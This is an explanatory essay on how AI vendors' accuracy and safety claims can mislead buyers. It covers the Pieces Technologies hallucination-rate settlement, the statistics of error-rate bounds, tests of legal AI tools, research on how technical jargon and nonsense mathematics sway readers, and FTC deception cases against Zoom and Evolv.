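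In the August announcement, Pieces didn't define "severe" or give the number of summaries it had checked. It compared its rate with studies in which as many as 10 percent of patients' medical records contained serious factual errors. A full record can run to hundreds of pages, so it has far more room for errors than a 100-word summary. A hospital executive quoted in the announcement was encouraged by how rarely clinicians edited the summaries, but clinicians correct only the errors they notice, and busy ones may not look for any.

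Texas investigated the company under the state's deceptive trade practices law. In a press release about the settlement, the office of Attorney General Ken Paxton (2024) alleged that the figures "were likely inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals". At least four major Texas hospitals were using the software. The office gave no alternative error rate, and because the parties settled, no court ruled on whether the claim was true.

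Pieces paid nothing, although the law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (Privacy World, *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims*, 2024). The company accepted duties that run through 2029 (Rangel, *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*, 2024). WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) describes them. Whenever Pieces advertises a measurement of its AI's output, it must either explain what the measurement means and how it calculated the figure or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. It must not misrepresent its products' accuracy or its testing methods, and it must tell customers about known or reasonably knowable limitations and about potentially harmful uses.

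A definition and a method would answer most of a buyer's questions. But the terms, as WilmerHale summarizes them, don't explicitly require Pieces to publish the number of cases or an uncertainty interval, so a company could meet them and still leave readers unable to judge how precise its figure is.

Pieces told The HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and that it reported its rate accurately (*Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*). It accused Paxton's office of misrepresenting the agreement, which it said doesn't mention the safety of its products. It also said the industry had no common system for grading the severity of hallucinations in hospital summaries. That is a fair defense of creating its own, but it makes publishing the definition of "severe" more important, because hospitals can't look it up anywhere else.

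The definition could account for much of the gap between this rate and others. In a 2024 study that Fox describes in *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*, 21 of the 50 medical summaries written by OpenAI's GPT-4o contained incorrect information. This doesn't contradict Pieces' figure, since it's possible that few or none of those errors were severe by the company's standard.

A spokesperson explained the company's method to the trade site Healthcare Dive. Pieces selects summaries at random, and a second AI system flags any that may contain a severe hallucination. A physician then reviews the flagged ones. Random selection is good practice, but if the physician sees only what the second AI flags, nobody counts the errors it misses. Assuming the physician judges correctly,

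observed rate = true rate × share of severe errors that the AI flags.

If the true rate were 1 in 10,000 and the AI flagged one severe error in ten, Pieces would observe a rate of 1 in 100,000. The AI may flag a far larger share. Pieces could find out by testing it on summaries with known severe errors, although planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Hospitals would also need to know whether the advertised rate counts errors before or after the physician corrects them.

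The company may have good answers. Its spokesperson said it gave Texas "extensive" documentation of its classification system, evidence and calculations. A hospital that had only the advertisement couldn't evaluate any of it.

Smarter Technologies bought Pieces in 2025. In its announcement of a joint product, Smarter Technologies (2025) promised to ensure that "every note is accurate" but gave no error rate.

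### The rule of three

Even a perfect reviewer has to check a great many summaries to support a rate of 1 in 100,000. If the true rate of severe errors is p and the cases are independent, the chance of finding none in n cases is (1 − p)^n. The rule of three comes from asking which value of p would bring this chance down to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0
p ≈ 3/n,

because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. So after n cases with no errors, the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than this, a clean result would occur less than 5 percent of the time.

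Zero errors in a small test is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, a review of 11 studies, reports that one of them found no fabricated answers to 60 questions from caregivers. The upper bound is 3/60, so the true rate could be as high as 5 percent. Nine of the 11 studies didn't systematically check for factual errors. In the Stanford pilot, no one reported severe harm, but a sample of about 100 summaries can rule out only rates above roughly 3 percent.

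To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, someone would have to check n = 3/0.00001 = 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error. Finding one would raise the required number to about 474,000.

Checking 300,000 summaries would take a lot of clinicians' time. Clinical Trials Arena's *Hallucinations in AI-generated medical summaries remain a grave concern* reports that in the study that tested GPT-4o, a trained clinician needed 92 minutes on average to label one summary. At that speed, the work would take 460,000 hours, or about 230 years full-time. Pieces' summaries are short, so ten minutes each might be enough, but checking them all would still take 25 years.

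The cases also have to be independent. Pieces' first million summaries covered about 72,000 patients, or roughly 14 summaries each. If the software wrongly records a patient's penicillin allergy on Monday, it may repeat the mistake in that patient's summary on Tuesday. In the worst case, where all of a patient's summaries are right or wrong together, 300,000 summaries count as only 21,600 cases, and the bound rises to about 1 in 7,200. Checking one summary per patient avoids this problem.

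The claim is still possible. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries by September 2024, so it had enough material for the test. Its original claim of less than 0.1 percent would have been much easier to support, because that takes only 3,000 clean summaries, or about three months of one physician's time at ten minutes per summary.

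In *Pieces Pioneers "Sculpted AI" for Health Systems using Amazon Bedrock*, Pieces Technologies said it also offered a contractual guarantee of very low rates of severe hallucinations, audited through its own program. Guarantees are one of Akerlof's remedies, but this kind protects a hospital only if the audit finds the errors.

### Legal tools sold as free of hallucinations

Other companies besides LexisNexis promised lawyers an end to hallucinations. Casetext wrote that its assistant, CoCounsel, "does not make up facts", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that the company's method reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". In this method, retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a legal database for relevant documents and a language model then writes an answer based on them. This helps because the model no longer has to rely on memory, but the search can return the wrong case,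 or the model can misread the case it is given.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues describe a trial run before their main test in which Lexis+ AI, the LexisNexis assistant, answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" standard from the *Casey* decision, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. A link to *Casey* would work, but a lawyer who relied on the answer would be badly wrong about the law.

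For the main test, the researchers wrote more than 200 legal queries and registered them in advance, which made it harder to drop inconvenient ones. They ran the queries on Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters tools and GPT-4, then reviewed the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained incorrect information or falsely claimed that a source supported a statement.

Lexis+ AI answered 65 percent of the queries accurately and hallucinated on about 17 percent. Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, from Thomson Reuters, was accurate on 42 percent and hallucinated on about 33 percent. The other Thomson Reuters tool, Ask Practical Law AI, had about the same hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI, but it gave incomplete answers to more than 60 percent of the queries, either refusing to answer or not supporting what it said. More than 40 percent of its complete answers were hallucinated, compared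 with about 21 percent for Lexis+ AI. A tool can lower its hallucination rate by declining to answer, so a seller should publish both figures.

A sample of about 200 queries is small by the standard of the Pieces claim, but it is large enough to rule out "nearly zero" on these queries, since the interval around 17 percent runs from roughly 12 to 23 percent. The choice of queries is a better ground for objection. The researchers wanted to find the tools' vulnerabilities, so their rates may be higher than a lawyer would see on routine work. The much lower rate that LexisNexis claimed could be right for a different set of questions, but outsiders can't tell unless the company publishes its questions, definition and results.

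The rates apply to products the researchers tested in the first half of 2024. They are good evidence that advertisements at the time overstated what the tools could do, but they provide little information about versions on sale in 2026.

The vendors could have made an accurate claim from the same study, since all three of their tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did.

### Benchmarks that measure something else

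A score can come from thousands of well-chosen cases and still not measure what its name suggests. MT-Bench scores correlated highly with general capability, and Ren and colleagues found in 2024 that many safety benchmarks also correlated strongly with capability and with training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model.

Those benchmarks are still useful. A model that knows more about drug interactions will probably recommend fewer dangerous combinations, and a hospital benefits whether the developer calls that capability or safety. The correlation matters when a developer credits the improvement to its safety work. Suppose existing models score one point higher on a safety benchmark for each extra point of capability. If a new model gains 10 points in capability and 12 in safety, only 2 of the 12 need another explanation.

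Ren and colleagues propose that safety research pursue goals that are empirically separable from general capability. Separability alone doesn't make a benchmark valid, because a score based on coin tosses would also be unrelated to capability. Someone still has to show that models with better scores cause less of the harm in question.

The more recent medical paper *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes a set of 260 examples for testing hallucination detectors. About half come from prompts that had reliably made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 hallucinate, and the rest come from nearly ideal answers that physicians had vetted. This balance makes the set useful for comparing detectors, since it contains plenty of both kinds of example, but a seller can't assume that every score from it will hold in a hospital.

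A detector might catch 90 percent of hallucinated answers and wrongly flag 10 percent of good ones. On the 260 examples, about 118 of its 131 alarms, or 90 percent, would be correct. In a hospital where 2 percent of 10,000 summaries contain a hallucination, it would correctly flag 180 summaries and wrongly flag 980. Only about 16 percent of its alarms would be correct, and staff might soon start ignoring them. An advertisement that "90 percent of alerts are correct" would accurately describe the benchmark result but seriously mislead readers about how the detector would perform in the hospital.

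The two halves of the set also come from different sources, so a detector could score well partly by recognizing polished writing. It would then miss a well-written answer with the wrong dose. Testing it on good and bad answers from the same model would help reveal this.

### Numbers with good support

*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* reports a rate that a buyer can use. The researchers tested an AI system that checks prescriptions for problems, with and without added drug information. The system hallucinated on 42 of 213 prescriptions (19.7 percent) without the information and on 10 (4.7 percent) with it. The lower count gives a 95 percent interval of about 2.6 to 8.4 percent.

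Human reviewers decided which alerts were hallucinations. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.81 for the system with added information and 0.86 for the one without.

Both versions processed the same prescriptions, so an easier set can't explain the improvement. The two versions had the same outcome on 179 prescriptions. Of the other 34, only the original version hallucinated on 33, and only the improved version on 1. If the added information made no difference, the 34 would tend to split evenly, and a split at least this lopsided would occur about once in 250 million tests.

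The researchers also reported that eight of the 10 remaining errors concerned drug interactions, mostly in prescriptions with more than two drugs, so a clinic whose patients take many medicines should expect a rate above 4.7 percent. The rate is also higher when counted per alert. The improved system raised 94 alerts, so a pharmacist reading them would find that about one in nine was a hallucination.

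Sellers can support claims of much lower failure rates when a computer can recognize the failure. For example, a seller might claim that its AI system never enters a dose above a fixed limit when it fills in order forms. A short program can check 3 million forms overnight. If it finds no violations and the orders are independent and representative, the rule of three supports a rate below 1 in a million. This rate wouldn't cover doses that are below the limit but wrong for the patient.

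An honest advertisement for the prescription system could read, "In a test on 213 outpatient prescriptions, our system gave a false warning or false advice on 4.7 percent, most often about drug interactions."

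## How technical wording affects trust

Sellers probably call a product "provably safe" because they expect the phrase to make customers trust it more. Experiments on similar wording suggest that it sometimes does, usually slightly and mostly among people who can't judge the technical content. But other researchers couldn't replicate some of the best-known results, and in a few studies technical language made readers more skeptical.

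### A meaningless equation

*The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) tested whether irrelevant mathematics makes research look better. Eriksson, a mathematician who had moved into social science, suspected that people in his new field admired mathematics they didn't understand. He recruited 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small tasks.

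Participants read the abstracts of two real papers, one about food sharing among foragers and one about the job prospects of people with criminal records. They rated the quality of each from 0 to 100. Eriksson had added a sentence to one abstract, chosen at random: "A mathematical model (TPP = T0 − fT0d²f − fTPdf) is developed to describe sequential effects." The sentence came from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and its symbols corresponded to nothing in either abstract.

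On average, people rated the abstract with the equation 4.7 points higher than the one without it. The table gives the difference by field, with 95 percent intervals calculated from Eriksson's averages and standard deviations.

| Field of degree | People | Advantage of the equation (points) | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
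| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 | 1.8 to 7.6 |

Eriksson's abstract says the effect was absent among people with medical degrees, but Good Authority's *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2013), a political scientist's blog post, says the equation impressed them. The study included only 16 people with medical degrees, too few to support either statement. The result for the 69 people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology is firmer, though Eriksson acknowledges that something other than mathematical training may explain it. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

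Readers of *Prestigious nonsense, tendentious frames*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, raised several objections to Eriksson's experiment. The participants earned 50 cents for about five minutes' work, so they may not have thought hard. They also saw only the abstract, and might reasonably have assumed that the full paper explained the model. One reader suspected that the word "model" had caused the effect. The experiment can't rule this out, because Eriksson didn't test the same sentence without the equation.

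Mark Liberman, who wrote the post, concluded only that irrelevant mathematics sometimes impresses readers who don't understand it. His caution is sensible, because there seems to be no direct replication of the experiment, and when researchers recently retested findings from 164 social and behavioral science papers of that period, only about half replicated.

### Irrelevant neuroscience

Researchers have studied the effect of neuroscience language on readers much more thoroughly than the effect of equations. In 2008 the psychologist Deena Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one, that people make more mistakes when they judge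 what others know, only restated the finding. Some participants read versions that also stated, without explaining anything further, that brain scans had linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe.

*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reports that Weisberg's team tested 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations. The irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings of the bad explanations among novices and students but not among experts, and it made the good explanations less satisfying to the experts.

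The Psychologist, a British magazine, reported a possible flaw in the study: the extra words may simply have made it harder to notice that the bad explanations were circular. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) found evidence that this does not fully explain the effect. In the first of their four experiments (385 students in total), irrelevant neuroscience also raised ratings of good explanations, which were not circular.

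The basic effect has held up in several replications. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated the test of bad explanations five times, with 797 people in total. When they combined their results with the original, adding neuroscience to the explanations raised ratings by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, with a 95 percent interval of 0.23 to 0.57.

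Väth and colleagues then ran their own online study of 430 people, whose expertise ranged from no high school diploma to a professorship in neuroscience. In their statistical model, the added neuroscience raised ratings most among people with the least education, barely changed them among people with a natural science degree, and lowered them among neuroscientists. They had hoped for 1,000 participants, but the link with expertise was still clear in the smaller sample (p < 0.001).

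They were more surprised by how little the quality of the explanations mattered. On a scale from −3 to 3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, even though the bad ones explained nothing. Some experts rated the bad ones 2 or 3.

*Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)* (Bennett and McLaughlin, 2023) combined the results of 60 experiments, which had 13,088 participants in total. Adding neuroscience to a text raised its ratings by an average of 0.25 standard deviations. If one randomly chosen person rated a text with the neuroscience and another rated it without, the first would give the higher rating about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the neuroscience had no effect.

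The true average may be smaller, because Bennett and McLaughlin found signs that studies that found no effect were less likely to be published. The effect also varied widely, and they estimate that in a new setting it could be anywhere from −0.22 to 0.72. If such effects follow a bell curve, irrelevant neuroscience would lower ratings in about one setting in seven.

### Explanations from a more basic science

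Marketing for AI safety borrows more from physics and mathematics than from neuroscience. In *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor tested whether other sciences have a similar appeal. They ranked six fields from top to bottom: social science, psychology, neuroscience, biology, chemistry and physics. They then wrote explanations that included uninformative references to the next field down.

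One question was why male anole lizards bob their heads in a mating display when only other males are nearby. A bad explanation was that they were seeking mates and that head-bobbing was common in the mating season. Another version added chemistry by mentioning testosterone, but still didn't explain why the lizards would display to other males.

The 259 participants were students and Mechanical Turk workers. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated explanations that included information from a more basic science 1.26 on average, compared with 1.04 for those without it. The difference between good and bad explanations was more than five times as large. When Hopkins and colleagues analyzed each field separately, the added science had a statistically significant effect only for psychology. The effects for physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience were in the same direction but weaker. For social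 science, adding psychology lowered the average rating from 1.13 to 0.90.

A seller who explains the behavior of AI agents with thermodynamics is also appealing to a more basic science, so the effect could plausibly carry over. But the effect reversed for social science, which is a reason not to assume that it would. A conference poster by Lonergan, Nagel and colleagues (2023), *The Effects of Reductive Explanations, Scientific Topic, and Political Attitudes*, gives another reason. It reports three preregistered studies that found no general preference for reductive explanations.

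Scientific language may persuade people even without difficult words. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) reports an experiment in which "fMRI imaging" was no more persuasive than "brain scans". If AI marketing works the same way, "based on the laws of physics" could mislead customers as much as a phrase full of thermodynamic terms, and removing jargon from an advertisement wouldn't necessarily make it less misleading.

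### Empty statements that sound profound

In 2015, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues studied sentences with no intended meaning. They used computer programs that put random buzzwords into grammatical sentences, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena." In their first study, students rated the profundity of these sentences at 2.6 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. The example about wholeness fails the test that Cohen credited to Brown, because its negation, "wholeness does not quiet infinite phenomena," sounds just as profound.

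Väth and colleagues note that people who were less reflective and had weaker verbal and number skills tended to be more impressed. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that training people to reflect would protect them. The ratings measure how profound a sentence sounds, and someone can find a slogan profound without wanting to buy anything.

Shane Littrell, a psychologist at Cornell University, applied the method to corporate jargon in a study published in 2026. More than 1,000 office workers rated the "business savvy" of computer-generated management talk. Those most impressed by it tended to do worse on tests of analytic thinking and workplace decision-making. Office workers resemble buyers of AI products more than students do, but the study tested management slogans, not technical claims.

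### Numbers that explain an AI system

People with technical training did better than others in the experiments on equations and neuroscience. *Explainability Pitfalls* (Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl, 2021) summarizes a less reassuring result from a study of AI explanations. The researchers showed people with and without a background in AI three kinds of explanation for an AI agent's actions. One gave reasons in ordinary language, another described the actions in ordinary language without reasons, and the third gave only numbers with no context.

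The numbers were Q-values, which estimate how much future reward each available action will bring. If a robot's Q-values are 4.2 for turning left and 3.1 for turning right, an observer can tell that left scores higher but not why. The robot may have detected a wall on the right, or it may have learned to favor left for no good reason.

Both groups put unwarranted faith in the numbers, for different reasons. People with an AI background associated numbers with logical, algorithmic thinking, even when they couldn't fully understand them. People without one assumed the agent must be intelligent because the numbers were hard to understand. The researchers had presented the numbers in good faith, but Ehsan and Riedl warn that a dishonest designer could exploit the same reactions.

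This doesn't necessarily conflict with Eriksson's finding. His equation had nothing to do with the abstracts, and someone used to equations could notice that its symbols were undefined. Q-values are standard in AI, so a trained person has good reason to expect them to mean something. Expertise may help people reject terms that are obviously out of place, such as "quantum trust", but offer less protection against a familiar measure that doesn't support the claim. An engineer who sees accuracy figures every day might accept "99 percent accuracy" without asking what the seller measured.

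### Brain images and charts

The evidence that pictures persuade people is weaker than the evidence for text. A 2008 paper by David McCabe and Alan Castel reported that people agreed more with a news article when a brain image appeared beside it. Other academics cited the paper widely, and some exaggerated its finding. Michael and colleagues wanted to build on the finding but had trouble reproducing it, so they ran ten experiments with 1,971 people.

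In a follow-up study, all participants read an article claiming that brain scans could detect lies, and about half also saw a picture of a brain. When the researchers combined their results with the original study's data, the image raised agreement by 0.07 points on a four-point scale (95 percent interval 0.00 to 0.14), compared with 0.26 in the original study alone. One possible reason is that the article already mentioned neuroscience, so the image added little. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues likewise found that adding brain images to neuroscience text had no further effect.

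The evidence on charts is similar. In 2014 Aner Tal and Brian Wansink reported that a simple chart made people more likely to believe a claim about a new drug, although the chart repeated information already in the text. According to Mic's *Want to Change Someone's Mind?*, 67 percent believed the claim without the chart and 97 percent with it. Discover's *Three Years Later, Coauthor of "Blinded with Science" Paper* later reported that journals had retracted several of Wansink's other papers, but not this one, for problems such as unreliable data.

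Dragicevic and Jansen (2017), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, suspected that the chart had simply helped people understand the drug's effect. They ran four experiments with 623 people in total. In three of them, the drug reduced the share of people who caught a cold from 83 to 63 percent. Participants said how effective they thought the drug was, then estimated how many of 20 people who would otherwise get sick would still get sick if they took it. The correct answer is about 15.

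Overall, the chart probably improved these estimates slightly, and it didn't make people believe in the drug more. In the last experiment, with 160 Americans, the chart made people believe in the drug less. Dragicevic and Jansen suggest that a bar labeled "Control" may have reminded people that the numbers came from a clinical trial, which could have flaws.

A chart that changes someone's mind may therefore have informed rather than fooled them. If a graph of error rates makes a hospital more willing to buy an AI product, a researcher would need to check what the staff learned from it before calling the graph misleading. Tal and Wansink also found that a chemical formula made a drug more convincing. That experiment is the closest of the three to Eriksson's equation, but Dragicevic and Jansen didn't repeat it.

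### When technical wording puts readers off

Jargon can also make a message less persuasive. In 2019 Olivia Bullock and colleagues had 650 people read about new technologies, such as self-driving cars, either with or without jargon. The jargon made the text harder to process, and this difficulty was associated with more resistance to the message, greater perceived risk and less support for adopting the technology.

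The classroom data from Väth and colleagues also count against a simple rule that technical wording persuades. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students in Germany each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge. Adding irrelevant neuroscience lowered the average rating of the good explanation by just over half a point on a scale from −2 to 2, and barely changed the rating of the bad one. The students rated explanations of only one finding, so the result may not apply to others. Results also varied so much from year to year that the pattern became stable only after about 400 students had taken part.

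In a 2021 study, Silas and colleagues had about 1,000 people read an explanation of how COVID-19 vaccination works. Unnecessary technical language improved ratings of a circular explanation but lowered ratings of a good one. People who rated their explanation more highly were also more willing to be vaccinated.

If this pattern holds for AI products, sellers without evidence have more to gain from unnecessary technical language than sellers with good evidence, because it makes a description of good evidence less convincing. A seller with good evidence should therefore describe it plainly. For example, "It let through 10 of 558 wrong answers" is already a clear reason to consider a product.

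### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because their participants differ. Väth and colleagues' model predicts that irrelevant neuroscience helps an explanation with novices and hurts it with neuroscientists. A study that mixed the two groups could find no average effect even if the wording influenced most participants. Eriksson's overall effect of 4.7 points also combines a large effect among people with education and other degrees with none among the scientists.

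The effect of technical wording also depends on the reader's task. Bennett and McLaughlin found stronger effects when people rated their own satisfaction or understanding than when they rated how convincing an argument was or reached a verdict as mock jurors. A reader can enjoy an explanation without acting on it. People in Eriksson's study could give a high rating without understanding the equation, but jargon is more of an obstacle to someone who has to follow the text, such as a nurse learning when an AI assistant will fail.

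Readers also judge science by whether they agree with its conclusion. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, showed people a newspaper article about an invented brain-scan study. In one version the researchers concluded that the death penalty deters crime, and in the other that it doesn't. The 125 people who had an opinion on the death penalty rated the neuroscience more highly when its conclusion matched their opinion. This match accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in ratings, and for about 12 percent in a second experiment, on abortion, among 128 people.

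Every participant in those experiments read about neuroscience, so Scurich and Shniderman can't say whether neuroscience persuaded anyone more than another kind of evidence would have. Their result still suggests a risk for buyers. A manager who has promised her board a chatbot by spring will welcome a claim that it is mathematically safe, and may examine that claim less carefully than a proof that it isn't.

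These explanations fit the results, but nobody designed the experiments as a set to test them. A convincing test would vary the reader's expertise, the task and the appeal of the conclusion in a single study.

### Language models as readers

Companies increasingly use language models to summarize vendors' documents and compare their questionnaire answers, so it matters whether technical wording also sways models. In a 2024 paper, *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, Guiming Chen and colleagues added fake references to some answers and asked people and language models to choose between answers. Both people and models sometimes changed their choice to the answer with the fake references.

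Newer models have since replaced those in that study and may be better or worse at ignoring such references. A fake reference is also different from an equation or a phrase such as "formally verified". A company can test its own model by giving it each vendor's answers twice, once as written and once in plain language with the same facts. If the vendors' ranking changes, the model is responding to the style.

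### From online panels to people who buy AI

None of these experiments tested an advertisement for an AI safety product, and none set out to recruit people who buy or regulate AI. Most participants were students or online workers who spent a few minutes on a task and lost nothing if they were wrong. The study of Q-values is the closest in subject, but its participants judged an AI agent's explanations rather than a company's evidence. A 2004 experiment cited by Dragicevic and Jansen may be the closest in purpose. It found that needless scientific jargon made messages selling unproven medical treatments more persuasive.

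Unlike the participants, professional buyers can take months over a decision, question the seller and hire an expert. Outside criticism may also help. According to Michael and colleagues, an earlier study found that brain-scan evidence had less influence on mock jurors when someone questioned its validity. But the US Department of Labor had time and staff, and the official who wrote its encryption requirements still took them from Meganet's brochure. Buyers may also see only the sales material, whereas the participants in many of these experiments at least had an explanation to evaluate.

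The size of the effect on AI buyers is therefore unknown. The experiments give reason to expect some effect on people without technical training, but they don't support the claim that the word "provably" wins contracts.

Researchers could test the effect of technical language directly by showing several hundred procurement staff a page about an AI filter. Each person would see one of four versions, written in technical or plain language and with or without a real test result. The researchers would then ask whether they would buy the filter and how many dangerous requests in 1,000 they thought it would miss. If technical language lowered that estimate when the page contained no test result, readers would be inferring evidence that wasn't there. Satisfaction ratings can't show this. The estimates are also closer to the question in advertising law, which depends on what a reasonable customer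 would take a claim to mean.

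## When the law treats a technical claim as deceptive

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main authority on deceptive advertising in the United States. The FTC (1983) set out its test in a policy statement that its commissioners still cite. A claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The FTC doesn't have to show that the seller lied or that any particular customer believed the claim.

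The reasonable consumer is a member of the audience the advertisement targets, so the FTC judges an advertisement aimed at doctors by how a reasonable doctor would understand it. If a claim has two reasonable readings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. But sellers aren't liable for every misunderstanding. In the FTC's example, a bakery may sell "Danish pastry" made in America even if a few customers think it comes from Denmark.

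The FTC looks at the whole advertisement, and accurate text may not correct a false headline because many people read only the headline. A careful technical manual therefore doesn't necessarily make up for a misleading product page.

The FTC presumes that explicit claims and claims that significantly involve safety matter to buyers, so a company that advertises safety will find it hard to argue that the claim was immaterial. The FTC is more reluctant to act over cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge, because a seller who lies about those loses repeat customers. By contrast, AI safety filters are usually expensive, companies rarely replace them, and their failures can stay hidden for years.

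### Evidence before the claim

Advertisers must also have substantiation, meaning a reasonable basis, for any objective claim before they publish it. Suppose a company advertises that its filter stops 98 percent of dangerous requests without having tested it, and a test a year later confirms the figure. Although the claim was true, the company still broke the law by publishing it without evidence. In its policy statement on substantiation, the FTC reserves the right to consider such late evidence, for instance when deciding whether a case is worth bringing.

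A company that writes "tests prove" in an advertisement must have tests that prove the claim. If an advertisement doesn't suggest a level of support, the amount of evidence required depends on such things as the harm a false claim would cause, the cost of getting evidence and what experts consider reasonable. The maker of a filter for swear words would presumably need less evidence than the maker of one meant to stop a chatbot from encouraging suicide.

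Some claims have stricter rules. The FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* lists practices the agency has already found unlawful. A seller may call a claim "scientifically proven" only with evidence that would satisfy the relevant scientific community. Claims about safety features require scientific evidence that qualified people have gathered and evaluated objectively. It is also deceptive to misrepresent "the level or type of substantiation for a claim", a rule that closely fits pseudo-rigorous language. For example, a seller who calls a good test a proof misrepresents the type of evidence, even if the product works well.

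### Three phrases under the test

The FTC probably wouldn't act against a chatbot maker for advertising "state-of-the-art safety" to parents, because it generally ignores puffery, exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously. Machine-learning engineers might read the phrase differently, because in their field "state of the art" often means the best published score on a benchmark. Whether a phrase counts as puffery also depends on the surrounding text. In the 1970s, a company argued that calling a television antenna an "electronic miracle" was puffery. The FTC disagreed because the advertisement also made grossly exaggerated claims about the antenna, and "miracle" would make people more likely to believe them.

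"98% accurate" is an objective claim, so the seller needs a relevant test to support it. A hospital will reasonably assume that the figure applies to medical questions, and a score on general trivia wouldn't support that.

"Mathematically guaranteed" is unlikely to pass as puffery, because it specifies what kind of support the claim has. If it were treated like "scientifically proven", the seller would need a proof that specialists accept and that establishes what customers take the guarantee to mean. A company that had proved only the last step of a process, as AWS has for its Automated Reasoning checks, could say that it "uses mathematical logic to compare a translated answer with your rules". Telling a bank that correct answers were guaranteed would be harder to defend. Specialists might understand the narrower meaning, so the same words could be lawful in a technical journal and deceptive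 in a brochure for bank managers.

### Zoom's encryption

From at least June 2016, the video-calling company Zoom told users that it protected meetings with end-to-end encryption, which means only the people in a conversation have the keys to decrypt it. According to the FTC's *Complaint* against the company, users who hovered over a green padlock saw the message "Zoom is using an end to end encrypted connection." The FTC alleged that Zoom's servers, some of them in China, kept keys that would have let the company access what people said in any meeting not hosted on a customer's own servers.

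Zoom also advertised 256-bit keys for AES, the standard cipher, but allegedly used 128-bit keys. In a 2015 blog post, the company claimed its encryption made it "impossible" for a hacker to get anything but garbled data. Sellers in the 1990s had similarly called their ciphers unbreakable.

The allegation about who held the keys was more serious than the one about key length. Trying every 128-bit key is already infeasible, so the shorter keys probably didn't expose anyone's meetings. Zoom also used AES in Electronic Code Book mode, which turns identical blocks of data into identical blocks of ciphertext and can reveal patterns. The FTC mentioned this weakness only in passing and explained the harm in terms of key length. The key-length allegation was enough for a deception case because Zoom had made an explicit claim about key length and had promoted its encryption as a reason to choose the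 service.

In April 2020 Zoom apologized for "incorrectly suggesting" that its meetings could use end-to-end encryption. It said it had never intended to deceive customers, but acknowledged that its use of the term differed from the commonly accepted definition. The FTC's test for deception doesn't require intent, and most of Zoom's customers couldn't have noticed the difference. About 88 percent of its roughly 600,000 paying customers in 2019 were businesses with ten or fewer employees.

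### Evolv's weapon scanners

Evolv sells walk-through scanners to schools, hospitals and stadiums. In 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had falsely advertised that its AI-powered Express scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut labor costs by 70 percent compared with metal detectors. In October 2022 one of the scanners reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. School officials increased the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50 percent. If that means the scanner flags half of the people carrying nothing dangerous, a school with 1,000 students would have to search about 500 of them every morning.

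A more sensitive scanner misses fewer knives but stops more laptops, so a seller who promises to catch weapons and ignore laptops has to show both results at the same setting. Catching every knife at high sensitivity and producing few false alarms at low sensitivity wouldn't support the claim. Buyers of AI filters face the same problem when a seller reports what share of dangerous requests the filter blocks but not what share of harmless ones it blocks.

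Evolv insisted that its Express scanner was a "weapons detection" system, not a metal detector. According to the digital rights group EFF, the FTC called this "solely a marketing distinction" because the scanners detect only metal. If so, they would miss a ceramic knife, however good the AI was.

Evolv also promoted a test by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security as the work of a "fully independent third party". *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) summarizes the FTC's allegations that Evolv had helped design the test, worked with the center to remove negative information from the report, and sponsored luncheons at the center's conferences. A buyer who saw only the word "independent" would have given the result too much weight.

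Evolv told NBC Chicago that the FTC's inquiry had focused on how it described the technology in past marketing materials.

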